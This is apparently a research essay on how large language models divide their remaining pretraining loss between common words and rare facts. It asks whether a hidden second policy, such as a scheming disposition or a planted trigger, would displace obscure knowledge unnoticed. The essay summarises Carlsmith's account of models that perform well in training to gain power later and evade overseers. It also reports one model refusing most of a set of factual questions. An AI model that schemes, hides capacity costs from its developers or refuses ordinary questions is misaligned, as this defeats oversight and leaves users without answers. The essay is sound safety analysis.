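# Long-tail knowledge, the remaining loss of large language models, and what a hidden second policy would displace

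## Pretraining loss, rare knowledge and the question of a second policy

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting it. Its average prediction error, the pretraining loss, falls more and more slowly as models grow and never reaches zero. One view is that most of the remaining improvement would come from predicting rare facts and rare words better. This view is relevant to the worry in AI safety that a model could also contain hidden machinery for deceiving its developers. If that machinery used some of the network's capacity, the model would have to be worse at something else. If it were worse at recalling obscure knowledge that hardly anyone asks about, the decline would be hard to notice.

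### Predicting the next token

Training text is split into tokens, which can be whole common words, fragments of rarer ones, digits or punctuation marks. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, measured in nats. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69 nats. If it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.61 nats. Pretraining loss is the average over all positions, so a two-token text with these two predictions would have a loss of 2.65 nats per token. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes a very large number of small adjustments to the network's parameters (its numerical weights), each in a direction that lowers this average.

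Some writers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.69 nats is a perplexity of 2, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining and teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

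### What the loss is made of

Some of the error is nobody's fault. After "my flight leaves from gate", nothing earlier in the text need settle which number comes next, and the best possible predictor can only spread its probability sensibly. The irreducible loss is the part due to unpredictability of this kind. Everything above it is reducible loss, which a better model could still remove. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) gives the split in its standard form. If P stands for the ideal predictor's probabilities and Q for the model's, then

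loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the ideal predictor's own loss and D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the ideal ones. The second term is zero only when the two agree. The first depends on the language and on how much preceding text the predictor can see, and no amount of training changes it.

The reducible part has two sources, and a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separates them. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

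L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One way to read the three terms is to imagine three predictors. The ideal one has loss L₀, the irreducible loss. The best predictor that a network of N parameters could possibly be does somewhat worse, and A/N^α is the gap. The network that training really delivers, after one pass over a finite text, does worse again, by B/D^β. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated L₀ at 1.69 nats, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With those exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about a fifth, and doubling the data cuts the third by slightly less.

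The second term concerns capacity, the amount a network can store and compute with its parameters. A model is capacity-bound if more capacity would lower its loss on the same data. Taken literally, the formula implies that every finite model is capacity-bound, because A/N^α never reaches zero, though the term becomes tiny for a large enough model.

More data can make up for limited capacity only up to a point. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to distinguish loss that a small model could remove by reading more text from loss that only a larger model can remove. On Hoffmann and colleagues' numbers, a one-billion-parameter model with unlimited text would level off at about 2.05 nats, while their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, comes out at about 1.92 after 1.4 trillion tokens. A model can therefore lack a fact because it saw the fact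 too rarely, or because it saw the fact often enough but lacked the capacity to store it, and a second policy would compete for that capacity.

These estimates are uncertain because a training run gives only the total loss. Researchers estimate L₀ and the other two terms by fitting a curve to the totals from many runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart, repeated the fit and got an irreducible loss of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, the two fits give similar totals, about 1.92 nats in the original and 1.97 in the new one, but the reducible part is about 0.23 nats in the original and 0.16 in the new one. The capacity term is a little over 0.08 nats in both, so the difference is in the irreducible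 loss and the data term.

Better fitting does not solve the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and searched for curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. When they extended these curves to much larger models, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

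The same uncertainty applies to frontier models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. Those figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so they are not comparable with the 1.69 above, and Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. Any estimate of the best models' remaining reducible loss therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve.

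### The long tail

In natural text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. In an idealised vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed the law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up about 46% of all text, and the 40,000 least common would make up 14%.

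Facts have a similar distribution. A small fraction appear very often in web text and most appear rarely, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). The long tail consists of the words, facts and tasks that each appear only a few times in the training text. It includes rare diseases, local statutes, holidays little known outside one region, and languages with little written material online. The survey finds no agreed definition in the literature. Researchers count rarity by token, by entity (the person, place or thing a text is about) or by document, and those counts can give different results.

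The sharpest difference is between rare tokens and rare facts. A rare token is a vocabulary item with low frequency in the training text. A rare fact is an association that the model met only a few times, and its answer may be an ordinary word or number. Suppose a sentence says that a small town's brass band was "founded in 1987". Years like 1987 occur all over the training text, but the link between this band and this year is rare. A model that has not stored the link can still tell that a year is coming, and might give the right one a probability of 0.01, while a model that has stored it might give 0.5. As in the earlier example, the losses are 4.61 and 0.69 nats, and the whole difference falls on a common token. Anyone who sorted the loss by token frequency would count this error under common tokens and miss the rare fact behind it.

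A model can also predict a rare word without having stored a fact about it. "Ptarmigan" is rare, but in an article about ptarmigans the model can copy it from a few lines up. Badhe and colleagues describe how the usual tokeniser vocabularies keep common English words whole and break rare names into long strings of fragments. These fragments may be common, so a very obscure name need not contain any rare tokens.

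Work on question answering already measures the rarity of facts rather than words. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a way to improve answers about obscure subjects, classes a question as long-tail when its subject entity's frequency is at or below a set threshold, however common the answer is. A finding about rare tokens is therefore weak evidence about rare facts, and the view that the remaining loss lies "in the tail" could be right about one and wrong about the other.

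### Scheming and the second policy

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) uses "schemer" for a deceptive AI that understands that it is in training and what the training process rewards. It deliberately performs well to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the probability of this outcome at roughly 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

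During training, a successful schemer looks much like a well-behaved model, but it has to do extra reasoning. It has to work out that good performance now serves its long-term aim, and keep checking whether a chance to escape or take over has arrived and whether an apparent chance is a trap. If it also tries to undermine its overseers in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. From here on, "second policy" means an additional, conditional way of choosing behaviour that sits in the same weights as the ordinary one. A disposition to scheme is the most important example, but the definition doesn't require a motive and would also cover a planted instruction to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears.

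Why should it matter to training that a model contains extra machinery? Carlsmith separates two ways of thinking about this.

In the "contributors to reward" frame, SGD selects only for high reward. Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely for whatever feedback signal the training process uses to update the model, which in pretraining is the loss. Simplicity and speed matter only insofar as they affect performance. Extra machinery is therefore a handicap because it takes up parameters or processing steps that could have been used to get more reward. Carlsmith's own example favours the schemer, which might get by with a simpler goal than an honest model, store that goal in fewer parameters and use the rest to score higher. The frame lets us compare such advantages and disadvantages by their effect on reward, but it doesn't settle which model would score higher overall.

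Under the "extra criteria" frame, factors other than reward can influence which model training produces. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive biases for whatever makes a learning process settle on one solution over another when the training data alone do not decide between them. If SGD is biased towards simple solutions, that could make a schemer more or less likely than a non-scheming model that performs equally well.

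Carlsmith is not sure the distinction matters in the end. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger told him that the two frames are dual views of the same question, one holding the biases fixed and comparing reward, the other holding reward fixed and comparing biases. Carlsmith responds with the example of a buyer who tries very hard to find the cheapest house but also has some other, poorly understood tastes, and says he would look at price to predict which house the buyer chooses.

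The choice of frame does matter in practice for a second policy. If the extra machinery did not raise the loss, there would be no training pressure to remove it under the first frame, while the second would leave open whether it would be removed. The argument about obscure knowledge belongs to the first frame because it concerns how much the machinery raises the loss and who or what would react to that increase.

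### The argument in four steps

1. The model is capacity-bound.
2. A second policy takes up some of its capacity.
3. To make room, the model loses the features that are least useful for lowering the loss.
4. Those features are mostly obscure facts.

If all four steps hold, scheming displaces a model's knowledge of rare facts, such as the founding dates of brass bands. The loss would rise very little, so the increase would be less likely to reveal the scheming or to make training remove it. Training may tolerate a small shortfall if it has what Carlsmith, in *On "slack" in training*, calls slack.

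The first step is assumed throughout. A model with spare capacity could hold both the second policy and its knowledge of brass bands, and would lose little or nothing. The second step is hard to deny, but how much capacity a second policy would need is an open question. A model that can already plan and reason about people might need only a small addition to scheme, and Carlsmith's own rough estimates, discussed in "How strongly training would push against a second policy", are small fractions of a model's resources.

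"Why limited capacity drops rare and complex patterns first" tests the third step, where a feature's usefulness means how often it applies multiplied by its benefit each time. The fourth step does not follow from the third. A feature can rank low because it is rare or because it is a small refinement of a difficult skill, and in the second case the model would lose some ability along with its trivia. "What models lose when capacity is taken away" tests the fourth step against experiments that shrink or prune real models.

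## How the loss is divided between common and rare words

The claim that the remaining loss lies "in the tail" can mean several things. Rare words may be the hardest to predict each time they appear, they may account for most of the total error, or they may be the words on which a larger model does much better than a smaller one. Any of these can be true without the others, and studies that seem to contradict each other have sometimes measured different things. The improvement with size matters most for a second policy, because a model that gives up some capacity should lose roughly what it would have gained from having it.

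### Three measures, and where "rare" begins

Take a test text of N words in which the word w occurs n(w) times. Averaging the model's loss over those occurrences gives the word's cost per occurrence:

μ(w) = (sum of the losses at all occurrences of w) / n(w)

The word's share of the total loss also depends on how often it occurs:

s(w) = n(w) μ(w) / Σᵥ n(v) μ(v)

where the sum runs over every word v in the text. To compare a small model with a large one, take the difference in cost and weight it by the word's frequency:

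g(w) = (n(w)/N) × [μ_small(w) − μ_large(w)]

The bracketed term is the gain per occurrence, and g(w) is the word's contribution to the gain. The contributions of all words sum to the difference between the two models' average losses, so we can calculate what fraction of an improvement comes from any group of words.

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text and has a loss of 1 nat per occurrence, while "ptarmigan" makes up one word in a million and has a loss of 12 nats. A larger model reduces these losses to 0.98 and 6 nats. The loss per occurrence falls far more for "ptarmigan", by 6 nats against 0.02. But because "the" is so much more frequent, it accounts for about 4,000 times as much of the smaller model's total loss and over 150 times as much of the improvement.

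A single rare word therefore has a negligible effect on the loss, and rare words matter only in large numbers. How many words count as rare depends on the cutoff. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, sorted a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens by frequency in 10.26 billion tokens of educational web text and split it into three bands, each covering about a third of all occurrences. The most common band contained 30 tokens, the middle band 1,215, and the rarest 49,059. A token in the rarest band could still appear up to 900,000 times in that text, so a result about "tail tokens" may concern tokens that the model has seen very often.

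### The vocabulary-imbalance study

*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) gives the most detailed division of the loss by word frequency. Kim wanted to explain why models improve when their tokeniser has a larger vocabulary. Kim trained the same small network, with 85 million parameters outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, on about 40 billion characters of educational web text. Only the vocabulary changed, from 24,000 to 196,000 entries, with five runs at each setting. Because different vocabularies split text differently, Kim added up the losses of each word's fragments to compare whole words.

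The 2,500 most frequent words covered 74.4% of the text and accounted for nearly 75% of the loss. The average loss per occurrence was therefore about the same for common words as for all other words, and common words dominate the total because they occur so often. The rarest 20,000 words, however, averaged 11.2 nats each with the smallest vocabulary and 13.4 with the largest, equivalent to giving the right word a chance of one in 72,000 and one in 660,000, respectively.

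The larger vocabulary raised the model's loss on the rarest words by 2.2 nats but lowered its average loss on the frequent words by about 0.1 nats. The overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136, and scores on standard benchmarks rose. Kim's explanation is that a vocabulary of 24,000 already contains nearly all of the common words as single tokens. Enlarging it mostly adds rare entries, and the model sees few examples of each.

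Here the model got much worse at something rare, and neither the total loss nor the benchmarks showed it, which is the kind of decline the argument about second policies depends on. If the affected words made up one in 10,000 of the text, an extra 2.2 nats on each would add only about 0.0002 nats to the average. The overlap between training text and tests also helps to hide the decline, since the same 2,500 words make up between 72% and 78% of the tokens in the benchmarks Kim examined. However, this case concerns rare words, and the decline came from changing the tokeniser while keeping the network's size fixed.

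### What larger models gain

Kim then asked whether adding parameters has the same effect as adding vocabulary. Kim compared three models from Pythia, an open family of different-sized models trained on the same data, and two from the newer OLMo-2 family. Kim gives each model's total loss and the share of that loss on the 2,500 frequent words. Multiplying the two gives the last two columns here.

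| Model | Total loss (nats) | Share on frequent words | Loss from frequent words | Loss from all other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 4.32 | about 48% | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 1B | 2.51 | almost 70% | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.26 | almost 70% | 1.58 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 2.35 | 71% | 1.67 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.12 | 72.5% | 1.54 | 0.58 |

From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the loss falls by 2.06 nats, and the frequent words account for only 0.49 nats of that, or about a quarter. From 1B to 6.9B, however, they account for about 70% of a 0.25-nat drop. In OLMo-2, they account for about 57% of a 0.23-nat drop.

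Kim concludes that the dominant effect of a larger model is to lower the loss on frequent words. Results across the full Pythia range contradict this, but the comparisons above one billion parameters support it, at least if "dominant" means contributing more to the reduction in loss.

The 160M model's result may not be reliable. If the words outside the top 2,500 make up about a quarter of the test text, a contribution of 2.25 nats means an average loss of about 9 nats per word. Guessing at random from Pythia's whole vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats. A working model of this size should do much better, and Kim's own 161-million-parameter model reached a total loss of about 3.2 nats on its test text.

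*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides an outside check on Kim's figures. It reports Pythia losses on web text from August 2026 of 0.658 nats per byte at 160M and 0.492 at 6.9B, a ratio of 1.34. The ratio in Kim's figures is 1.91. Applying the smaller ratio to Kim's 6.9B result would put the 160M model at about 3.0 nats instead of 4.32. The check is rough because the texts differ and the 6.9B figure comes from a variant trained on deduplicated data. But the 1.3-nat discrepancy is more than half of the improvement that the three-quarters figure divides up, so that figure is weak evidence for the tail.

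The 70% figure for the larger Pythia models is also less informative than it looks. The frequent words' share of the loss is about the same at both sizes, so the loss from frequent words and the loss from all other words each fell by about a tenth. The figure is also sensitive to rounding, because an error of one percentage point in either share moves about 0.025 nats, a tenth of the gain, from one group to the other.

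OLMo-2 gives the more useful comparison. Its loss from frequent words fell by about 8% and its loss from all other words by about 14%. If the frequent words again cover three quarters of the text, the loss fell by about 0.18 nats per occurrence of a frequent word and about 0.39 nats per occurrence of any other word. The frequent words account for more of the total reduction only because they occur three times as often. These shares are also rounded, and plausible rounding errors could put the frequent words' part of the reduction anywhere between about half and two thirds.

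Kim also compares the most common and rarest words in a list with counts from a trillion-word web corpus. As model size increased from 1B to about 7B parameters, the average loss on the 2,500 most common words fell by 0.46 nats in Pythia and 0.40 in OLMo-2. On the 10,000 rarest words in the list, it fell by only 0.06 in Pythia and 0.08 in OLMo-2. This comparison is the best support for Kim's conclusion, but it has two problems.

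One problem is that the listed words are extremely rare, some appearing as few as 10,000 times in a trillion words, or once in 100 million. The comparison therefore leaves out most of what lies between common and extremely rare. (The OLMo-2 totals given with it, 2.22 and 2.00 nats, also differ from the 2.35 and 2.12 that Kim reports elsewhere.) The other problem is that Kim's smaller models behave differently. With the 24,000-entry vocabulary and a similar amount of text, going from 85 million to 450 million parameters cut the average loss on the rarest 20,000 words by about 1.5 nats and the average loss on the frequent words by 0.3.

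Kim's averages for the 2,500 frequent words are 4.48, 3.76 and 3.38 nats in the three Pythia models. These cannot be average losses per occurrence in running text. The frequent words make up three quarters of the text, so at 3.76 nats each they would contribute 2.82 nats to the loss, but the 1B model's entire loss is 2.51. Evidently the averages count each word once, so "the" weighs no more than the 2,500th word on the list. We can infer little about the total loss from a change in such an average, because "the" weighs far more in the total.

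These results don't separate rare words from rare facts. The answer to an obscure question is often a common token, like the brass band's founding year, so an unknown part of the gain on Kim's frequent words may come from knowledge of rare facts.

### Rare words in earlier work

An earlier study, *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It examines why larger language models are worse at predicting how long people take to read a word. The predictions are based on the model's loss on the word, which psycholinguists call surprisal, because people read less predictable words more slowly.

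Oh and colleagues tested four model families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia, with sizes from 70 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from four collections of English text, including newspaper editorials and an Agatha Christie novel. They sorted the observations into fifths by the frequency of the word being read. In every collection, the tendency of larger models to predict reading times worse was strongest on the rarest fifth. Surprisal also differed most between small and large models on these words, and the larger models predicted them too well to resemble human readers.

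In Pythia's saved checkpoints, models of all sizes mainly learned to predict frequent tokens up to step 256 of 143,000. Size made no clear difference up to step 1,000, about two billion tokens into training, but from step 2,000 onwards the larger models predicted better. By the end of training, the gap between sizes was wider for each rarer fifth of tokens.

A larger gain per rare word is compatible with most of the total gain falling on common words. Oh and colleagues compared the gain per occurrence within fifths of the words people read, while Kim's conclusion is about the contribution to the total. If the rarest fifth gains 0.5 nats per word and everything else gains 0.15, the rarest fifth contributes 0.10 nats to the average and the rest contributes 0.12, so common words contribute more in total even though each rare word gains more. The OLMo-2 figures have this pattern.

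The groups of words also differ. A fifth of all the words people read is a broad group with many ordinary nouns and adjectives, unlike the 10,000 rarest entries of a trillion-word list. The gain per occurrence may be largest for moderately rare words and smaller for words so rare that neither model has learned them. That would fit both Oh and colleagues' results by fifths and Kim's direct comparison, but not the large improvement that Kim's small models showed on their rarest words.

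Oh and colleagues tested whether larger models predict rare words better because they make better use of distant context. They cut the preceding text to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. On the rarest fifth of words, this worsened the larger models' predictions more than the smaller ones', so the larger models had been making better use of distant context. Even with only nine tokens, the larger models still predicted these words better, which Oh and colleagues attribute to stronger local associations.

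High loss on rare words does not necessarily mean that a model lacks obscure facts. A model that predicts the return of a name from two pages earlier is using a general skill, even if the name is a rare word. If a second policy displaced that skill, the loss on rare words would rise, but the model would also be worse at reading.

### A high loss need not be a reducible one

The loss on each occurrence of a rare word can be high even when there is little left to learn about the word. If a surname makes up one word in a million and nothing in the text makes it more likely, even a predictor that knows its frequency exactly has a loss of 13.8 nats on it. The 11 to 13 nats on Kim's rarest words could be mostly a failure of the model or mostly unpredictability, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

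The split into irreducible and reducible loss can also be made word by word. Let P(w|c) be the ideal predictor's probability for the word w after the context c, and Q(w|c) the model's. Then

μ(w) = average of −ln P(w|c) + average of ln [P(w|c) / Q(w|c)]

with both averages over the occurrences of w. The first term is the irreducible part. The second is the word's part of the reducible loss, and unlike the total it can be negative. If the ideal predictor gives a surname a 1% chance and the model gives it 2%, the model looks better than ideal whenever the surname does come up, and pays for this on the occasions when another word comes instead. Only the sum over all words is guaranteed not to be negative. A ranking of single words by reducible loss is therefore slippery even in theory.

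*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained models on artificial text from a random source with known probabilities, so the text's entropy was known exactly. The experiment used several levels of randomness. From the most predictable to the most random, the entropy, which is the irreducible loss, rose from 1.65 to 6.81 nats. The errors from the model's limited form and from limited data barely changed, together going from 0.14 to 0.13 nats. A third term, for memorising repeated data, rose from 2.3 to 5.4 nats, but a model that reads its text only once would largely avoid it.

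Comparing models gives better evidence of reducible loss than a high loss does. If a larger model has a loss 0.23 nats lower on the same text, then at least 0.23 nats of the smaller model's loss was reducible. The improvement with size is therefore better evidence about capacity than the loss per occurrence or the share of the total loss. But it gives only a lower bound on the reducible loss, because the larger model is imperfect too.

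A word's average loss also hides large differences between its occurrences. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, point out that words inside fixed phrases such as "in the long run" have hardly any alternatives, so models predict them at very low loss. Their tokeniser can store common phrases as single tokens, and it spreads difficulty more evenly over the text. The division of loss between easy and hard tokens can therefore depend on where the tokeniser cuts the text.

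In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual occurrences of words, each in its own context, instead of averaging over all occurrences of a word. They used over 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss at a given position typically stays on a high plateau, drops within a fairly short stretch of training, and then stays on a lower plateau. The average loss falls smoothly because it combines many such drops at different times. They found the same pattern when they compared models of different sizes, all trained on 10 billion tokens, with the loss at each position dropping at a particular model size.

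If capacity works this way, a slightly smaller model would lose some predictions almost entirely and keep most of the others intact. Which ones it loses would depend on which positions have their loss drop last. Wang and colleagues found, as Oh and colleagues had, that models learn rare tokens later in training than common ones. They also found that models learn code, question answering and explicit reasoning later than books, papers and general web text, and that tokens whose prediction depends on distant context come later too. These results make it doubtful that the last things a model learns are all trivia. They are only indirect evidence about displacement, however, because the order of learning during training may differ from the order in which extra capacity helps.

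At some positions, the loss never drops. *Rho-1* (2024) had already described "hard tokens" that resist convergence, and Wang and colleagues classify some tokens as unlearned. A flat, high loss looks the same whether the next word is random or the model is still too small to predict it.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the reducible loss at individual positions. They calculate the divergence between a model's predicted probabilities and those of a larger model, which they use in place of the ideal ones. For Pythia, the larger model has 30 billion parameters. The estimate depends on the choice of larger model and misses any error the two models share.

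They also compare models that differ only in their random starting point and data order. Where two such models disagree about the next token, at least one must be wrong, so some of the loss there is reducible. For the larger public models, this disagreement tracked the estimated reducible loss better than the model's own uncertainty did. This is direct evidence that the positions that are hard to predict are not the same set as those where the model can improve, even if the two overlap. Disagreement shrank as models grew, but more slowly at difficult positions, so these made up a growing share of it.

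Their estimates of the floor give a rough idea of how much of the loss is reducible. For recent web text, the central estimate is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The 6.9B Pythia model's loss is 0.492, so between a third and nearly half of it is reducible. Even though this model is far from today's best, half or more of its loss probably can't be removed by any improvement. Frequent words account for 70% of its total loss, but their share of the reducible loss may differ.

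Ravanbakhsh and colleagues group positions by difficulty, which is not the same as rarity. A table of reducible loss by word frequency would clearly improve on the figures above, but it would still count the brass band's founding year, a rare fact, among the common words. Measuring how much of the reducible loss comes from rare facts would require sorting facts by how often they appeared in training, then testing whether a larger model recalls the ones a smaller model does not.

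## Which facts larger models recall and smaller ones do not

To find out which facts only larger models recall, researchers estimate how often each fact appears in training text and ask models of several sizes about it. They usually mark the answers right or wrong instead of measuring the loss, so their results show which facts a model can recall but not how much those facts contribute to the loss.

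### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took quiz questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and estimated how many training documents supported each answer. They found these documents with entity linking, in which software matches the names in a text to entries in a database of people, places and things. A search for exact wording would miss most of the documents. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

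These counts are rough. The team read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and 33% contained enough to answer the question while another 27% contained something relevant. Pairing the two names still matters, because among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning either entity alone no longer predicted accuracy. The link between the two has to be common, as with the brass band and its founding year.

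Accuracy rose steeply with the number of supporting documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around ten supporting documents and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. Larger models were also more accurate, even on common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 supporting documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter model in the same family.

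Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on the rarest questions, and models given a passage containing the answer showed roughly the same trend. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having more supporting documents in the training data causes higher accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that supported those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. This removed about 30% of the text, so they compared the two models only on the affected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many supporting documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly.

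The experiment shows that exposure causes recall. It doesn't test capacity, because the two models were the same size. The evidence on capacity comes from comparing BLOOM models of different sizes. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents, their accuracy rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line to human accuracy and concluded that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters. (Their introduction mentions 10¹⁵, so the estimate was loose from the start.)

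### A ladder of obscurity

The broadest current evidence comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), first posted in April 2026 and revised since. Li built a test of 1,400 factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity, and later removed 89 ambiguous ones. GPT-5 generated most of the easy questions. The harder ones came from Wikidata, a public database, and from publication records. They ask, for example, when a museum or sports club opened, or what a little-known computer scientist works on.

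Across 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). The next table shows the gain by tier and the reference models that Li used to sort the questions. Each tier contains the questions that its reference model answered and the previous reference model did not.

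| Tier | Reference model | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1,000B | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none answered correctly | 2.2 |

Size helped most on facts between the first and last tiers. Even small models could answer much of the first tier, and the largest open models still failed most of the last. A model can only lose facts that it has stored, so the facts at risk from a second policy are the most obscure ones it has learned.

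An entity's fame is a poor guide to which facts only larger models recall. On the Wikidata questions about well-known entities, the tested models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that a fact about a famous entity can still be rare. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, for example, while very few give its opening year.

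Li also looked at mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so the parameters active for a given token are a small part of the total. Total parameters predicted accuracy better than active ones, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if storage is the limit, since a sub-network that is idle for one token can still hold facts for another. But *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), an independent check of Li's first version, argues that the R² figures exaggerate the difference. The active parameter counts fall in a narrow range, which lowers their R². Measured by typical error in predicting a model's size, active parameters were only about 13% worse.

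Newer models did not recall measurably more than older models of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the recall analysis in several ways, including without the open-weight reference models, and found no meaningful trend.

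Li concludes that developers can pack skills, but not arbitrary facts, into fewer parameters. We would expect a fixed amount of recall per parameter if models were short of storage. It could also mean that developers have kept training on similar web text, which gives each rare fact a similar number of exposures.

Li originally created the test to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models, but it does this badly. Its 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so the interval for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC found that Li's code had raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the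 criticism, changed the scoring, and now gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Refusals make the problem worse, because a model can score low either because it lacks the facts or because its developer trained it to be cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% and scored over 20 points higher on the whole test.

### Were the questions chosen to favour larger models?

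Li put a question into tier 4 if the 235-billion-parameter reference model answered it correctly and the 32-billion one did not. Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, because Li thought such results usually point to an ambiguous question. This removed about 15% of the candidates, but it also removes any fact that the smaller model really knows and the larger one doesn't.

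The design of Li's test determines much of its result. By construction, the smallest reference model answers one tier out of seven, and the model with about 1,000 billion parameters answers five. That is a rise of 57 points over roughly 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as the 16 points Li found across all 93 models. The peak in the middle tiers also depends partly on which reference models Li chose.

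Li responds to the circularity objection by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the line to the others and predicting the missing model's size. The fit barely changes, so no single model drives the result. But this doesn't answer the objection, because Li still tests every model on the same filtered questions.

However, the selection could not guarantee that other developers' models would follow the same order. Four of the five open reference models are from the Qwen family, yet the questions also separate small from large models across 19 developers, which suggests that different models learn facts in a broadly similar order. On SimpleQA, a factual test whose questions Li did not select, size accounted for 90% of the variation in published scores, though only ten models had them. Larger models clearly recall more obscure facts, but the straight line and its slope are much weaker evidence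 about how the gains are spread between common and rare facts.

### Size and frequency in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) avoided this kind of selection in *Predictable Confabulations* by choosing topics by subject and specificity. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from health and climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service scored each reference by comparing it with real publications, and another model scored its relevance. They multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1. The lead author co-founded the checking service, but the other authors tested it against human judgments and found that it never accepted an invented reference as real.

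They fitted the results from 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token, with

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database. S stands in for how often the topic appears in training text, which they could not measure. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

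The largest model in the fit has 405 billion parameters. For climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the expression in brackets is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, and the predicted quality is 0.81. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has only 32 works, the expression is 3.86 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −0.64, and the predicted quality is 0.35.

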